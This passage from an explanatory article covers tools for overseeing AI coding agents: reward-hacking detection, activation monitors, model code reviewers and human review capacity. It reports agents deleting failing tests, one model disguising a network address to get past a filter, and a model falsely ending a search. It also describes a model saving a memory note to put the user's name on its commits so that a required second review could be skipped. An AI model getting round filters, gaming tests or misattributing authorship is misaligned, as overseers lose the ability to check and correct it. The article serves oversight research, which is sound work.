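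In another experiment, the researchers turned the leaked answer into a small calculation. The scratchpad monitor could catch models that used these harder hints, because they had to write down the calculation, but it tended to miss models that used a direct hint. So TRACE is most useful for simple shortcuts, which a model has the least need to write down. It can also help developers find a loophole they don't know about. When the researchers sorted responses into two groups and asked a model how the groups differed, it identified the ID number if they had sorted by TRACE score, but not if they had sorted by the monitor's verdicts.

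TRACE is harder to apply to a coding agent, because an agent takes hundreds of steps and so may have no single answer to force early. For more complex cases, Wang and colleagues suggest making the model wrap up its reasoning instead. TRACE could also miss what happened in the deleted-test episode. The model seems to have repaired the code that the five tests checked, so it might have earned its reward no earlier than in an honest run.

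A high score doesn't always mean that a model cheated, because a model that solves an easy problem at once and then keeps writing also gets one. These false alarms will become more common as models get better at reasoning without text. The method also needs a written scratchpad to cut, and in one coding setting the smallest model stopped writing one altogether. If the model was already cheating before training, the threshold will be too high.

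Wang and colleagues mention a related 2026 method that measures a model's effort by counting the tokens whose predictions keep changing in its late layers. The method needs access to the model's internals, and they leave open whether it would detect hidden reward hacking. TRACE needs the raw scratchpad and the ability to restart the model partway through it, so in practice it can be used by model developers and people who run open-weight models.

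### Rerunning a task with one detail changed

Any user can run a task again with one detail changed. Wang and colleagues tested whether a model had relied on a leaked answer by replacing that answer with a wrong one. A model that had worked out the solution itself should still get it right, but one that had copied should now fail. This test doesn't depend on what the model wrote about the leaked answer.

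For the deleted test, one could add a sentence stating that the grader will run the whole test suite, and compare how often the model deletes a failing test with and without it. One run of each version wouldn't be enough, because a model often behaves differently when it repeats the same task. If deletion occurs in a share p₁ of *n* runs without the sentence and p₂ of *n* runs with it, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

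(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

Suppose the behaviour appears in 30% of runs with one version of the prompt and 10% with the other. With 50 runs of each version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 5 to 35 percentage points, so the sentence that differs between them probably matters. With 10 runs of each, the interval includes zero. A company choosing a coding agent may be able to afford a hundred runs, but someone fixing one bug may not. If the behaviour occurs once in a thousand runs, even a company would struggle to do enough runs. Developers can shorten each run by starting the model just before the suspicious step, as Anthropic did in its study of destructive actions.

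The result can be hard to interpret because a model can use a sentence about running the whole test suite to learn what the grader rewards and also to infer what the user wants. Researchers can deal with this by trying several changes that share only the suspected cause, along with a wording change that shouldn't matter. They should also be careful about concluding that a model was confused just because clearer instructions stopped the bad behaviour, since a model that understood the original instructions might also behave better when the new ones leave less room for excuses.

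### Activation monitors as a safeguard

An activation monitor can flag a run even when its text and actions look normal. Users of a commercial coding agent depend on the developer to do this monitoring.

Anthropic searched samples of Claude Mythos Preview's training transcripts with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and flagged a transcript if a feature's highest value was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. By June it was running probes on every transcript for most of Claude Mythos 5's post-training.

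A threshold like this produces many false alarms. If ordinary transcripts resemble the reference set, about 1% will exceed the threshold for any one feature. With 20 independent features, about 18% would exceed the threshold for at least one. Anthropic therefore has a Claude model group the flagged transcripts and filter out the harmless ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. Researchers then look at the most worrying cases.

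In one case Anthropic describes, Claude Mythos 5 had to search a collection of papers exhaustively. It made one search, reported that there were no relevant papers and stopped. A probe for instruction violations flagged the transcript, and the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it represented its token budget as nearly exhausted, although it had 2.43 million tokens left. A user could have seen from the log that the search was too short, but the activations also suggested a possible cause, which is more useful to a developer fixing the problem.

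In another case, the model had instructions not to access the internet directly. After a filter blocked its first attempt, it wrote that it would just see whether the network was reachable, then disguised the address to get past the filter. The NLA described this as a deliberate trick. The command was in the log too, but the written explanation could have led a hurried reviewer to ignore it.

Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that its monitors had exposed, but states for both models that it never used the monitors' scores as a direct training signal. It doesn't give a reason alongside those statements, but the likely one is easy to explain. Suppose developers subtracted a penalty from the reward, so that the model trained on

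R − λs

where *s* is the monitor's score and λ sets the size of the penalty. The model could improve this total by no longer misbehaving. It could also improve it by representing the misbehaviour in a way that the monitor no longer detects, and the reward would be the same in both cases. Baker and colleagues found this kind of evasion when they penalised what a model wrote in its scratchpad. Wang and colleagues expect that training against TRACE would have the same effect, though they haven't tested it.

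Keeping the scores out of the reward reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. If developers repeatedly fix what a monitor flags and leave what it misses, they still select, though much more weakly, for problems the monitor can't detect.

### How many defects a model reviewer finds

A model reviewer usually reads a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase. How well it does depends heavily on what it has to review. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) took defects that developers had found and fixed in 11 open-source Python projects. They traced each defect to the pull request that had introduced it, then gave that pull request to review agents to see whether they would find the defect.

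The best agents found about a third of the defects, including up to 48.8% of the serious ones and about 26% of those of medium severity. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found only 8.1%, although the judges considered 78% of its comments useful. A team that chose a reviewer by how sensible its comments looked could easily pick one that misses most defects. Pereira and colleagues conclude that such agents should assist human reviewers and not decide alone whether to merge code.

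The strongest reviewer tested used GPT-5.2, so newer models may do better. Some comments may also have been about other real defects, which didn't count. The judges were models too. On a sample of 60 comments, one judge agreed with the majority of three expert developers 71.7% of the time, though the experts often disagreed with each other.

Farrag's results look far better. Six recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewed short Python and Java programs and accepted only about 1% of the buggy ones. They also rejected 3.7% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9% when also asked to explain and fix the problem. If 10 out of 100 programs were buggy, asking for the explanation and fix would add about two false alarms.

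The newer models probably explain part of the gap between the two studies, but the tasks are also very different. Farrag's reviewers had a short program and a written requirement to compare it with. A defect in a pull request may depend on code elsewhere in the project, as with the broken invoice export in the invented web shop, or on something the author meant but never wrote down.

Models also get worse at reviewing code as the number of rounds increases, according to *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tested them on 2,269 real review tasks in five programming languages. This matters for coding agents because they can revise and resubmit until the reviewer approves. The reviewer then acts as a grader, and an agent that learns what satisfies it may do only that much.

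*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which models trained to criticise code caught more bugs than people working alone but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone. A company testing a model reviewer should therefore count its false alarms as well as the defects it finds.

### Whether models favour their own family's work

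A model may be too lenient when it reviews code written by a model from the same company. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 rated transcripts more favourably when told that another instance of Claude had produced them. To test Claude Mythos 5 for the same bias, Anthropic had it grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading output or unauthorised actions. The model graded each transcript twice, once after being told it came from Claude and once after being told it came from another company's model. Anthropic found no significant preference.

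That is reassuring about the label, but a model may also favour its own work without being told who wrote it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked medical answers, including their own, and every model ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding who had written the answers removed only about 8% of the effect. Anthropic's test changes only the label, so if the same holds for code, it could miss most of the bias.

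There is less evidence specific to programming. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) found self-preference in five of the six judges it tested. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, but the paper cites another study in which that model strongly favoured its own programming answers and was biased against its own medical ones. A result averaged over many subjects can therefore hide a bias in programming.

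Some apparent favouritism may be accurate judgment, because a good model's answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes research that uses tasks with verifiable answers to separate favouritism from accurate judgment. It also describes evidence that judges favour models that function similarly to themselves. Choosing a reviewer from another company is still sensible, but its judgment may not be fully independent.

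### How an author's explanation sways the reviewer

A reviewer normally sees the author's description of a change. If an agent wrote the change, it probably wrote the description too. According to *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), how an author presents a change can make model reviewers miss known security flaws, and removing the description restored all the relevant detections.

The reviewer needs to know what the code is for, and it can learn this from the user's original request and rules, which the agent didn't write. A company could have the reviewer judge the code against those first, then show it the agent's summary and ask whether the summary matches the code. In the deleted-test episode, the reviewer would then have reached its first verdict before seeing the agent's argument that the file was redundant.

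### The avoided second review

All of this assumes that the review takes place. In one of the 886 everyday sessions that Anthropic examined, a user asked Claude Mythos 5 to help get an urgent pull request merged. Because an agent had written the changes, the company's rules required two approvals instead of the one required for a human author.

In an earlier session, the model had saved an instruction in its memory files to always name the user as the author, because this reduced the number of approvals. The model noted that once the commits carried the user's name, the user could approve the pull request alone, "which collapses the whole chain". It followed the saved instruction and prepared a commit with identical content under the user's name, but a permission check blocked the upload. The model then stopped trying and told the user that this step was "yours to run".

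The model wrote down what it was doing and why, so its reasoning was not hidden. This is still a serious failure of oversight, because the false author's name would have misled the review system. Anthropic counted nine of 886 sessions (about 1%) in which the model worked around a block instead of stopping.

A rule about who wrote the code is weak if the agent can fill in the author's name. The review system should instead identify the author from the login that uploaded the change, and agents should have their own logins. The memory file carried the workaround from one session into the next, so someone should also check what agents save there. A reviewer who reads only the code would never find an instruction saved in that file.

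### Can a reviewer's reasons be trusted?

Models routinely leave influences out of their written reasoning, and a model reviewing code may do the same. It might approve a change because the description was confident or the style was familiar, then write that the logic looked sound, without mentioning the real influence even in its scratchpad.

This matters less for a rejection, because a person can often check the stated reason. In one of Farrag's examples, Claude Haiku rejected a function meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It showed that, given 35 and 21, the function would keep calling itself with the same values, and it proposed a fix that returned 7. A developer can run both versions and see whether the model was right, whatever else influenced it. But when a reviewer approves a change because it "looks correct", the developer has no specific claim to test.

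A reviewer can be right to reject code but give the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) describes a reviewer that blocked an unsafe pull request because of a supposed problem with how a web page displayed a secret. The actual flaw was that the code didn't check who owned the data. A test that counted only verdicts would have marked the review as correct, but the developer would have fixed the wrong thing.

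Seeding known defects tests a reviewer without relying on its explanations. Someone inserts defects into otherwise sound changes, mixes them with unaltered changes, and records how many defects the reviewer finds and how often it raises a false alarm. They also check whether each explanation identifies the inserted defect, and remove the defects before anyone merges the code. A reviewer that finds 18 of 20 defects has a detection rate of 90%, but with so few defects the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

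Farrag had models judge the explanations given for correct rejections, and they found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted defect. To test these judges, Farrag gave them 30 genuine explanations and 30 rewritten to blame an unchanged line. The judges classified all 60 correctly, so they weren't accepting just any plausible explanation.

Seeding defects can also show whether the reviewer's stated reasons are complete. Suppose a reviewer is given the same defect many times, half the time with a reassuring description from the author. If it approves the change much more often with the description, but its explanations mention only the code, then the explanations omit something that influenced the decision. The same comparison works for the author's name or the style of the code. It can't show the motive for the omission, which may be habit.

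Seeded defects may be easier to find than the ones agents introduce, because people insert the defects they can think of. A reviewer may also recognise an artificial defect as a test and look harder than usual. A company can reduce both problems by reintroducing defects it has already fixed in its private repositories. Defects from public projects are less suitable, because the reviewer may have seen the fix in its training data.

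### Human review capacity

Human reviewers can ask what a change is for and notice when something important is missing, but there aren't enough of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times.

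| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 by the end. The number with no written comment from a human reviewer rose fourfold, from about 61 to about 245. About half of all pull requests got a human approval without any comment, both before and after.

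The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and neither did follow-up fixes. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see smaller changes.

Monthly commits on GitHub, the largest host of shared code, also rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August, according to GitHub figures cited in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*. At that rate, most companies won't be able to have a person read every change carefully.

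Automatic checks can handle questions with a definite answer, such as whether a test has disappeared or a forbidden tool has run, and send the exceptions to a person. A model reviewer can review the rest and flag lines that deserve attention. A person should still review changes to tests, permissions, backups and the review rules, and write down what they checked, even if the agent's explanation is convincing and the model reviewer has found nothing wrong.
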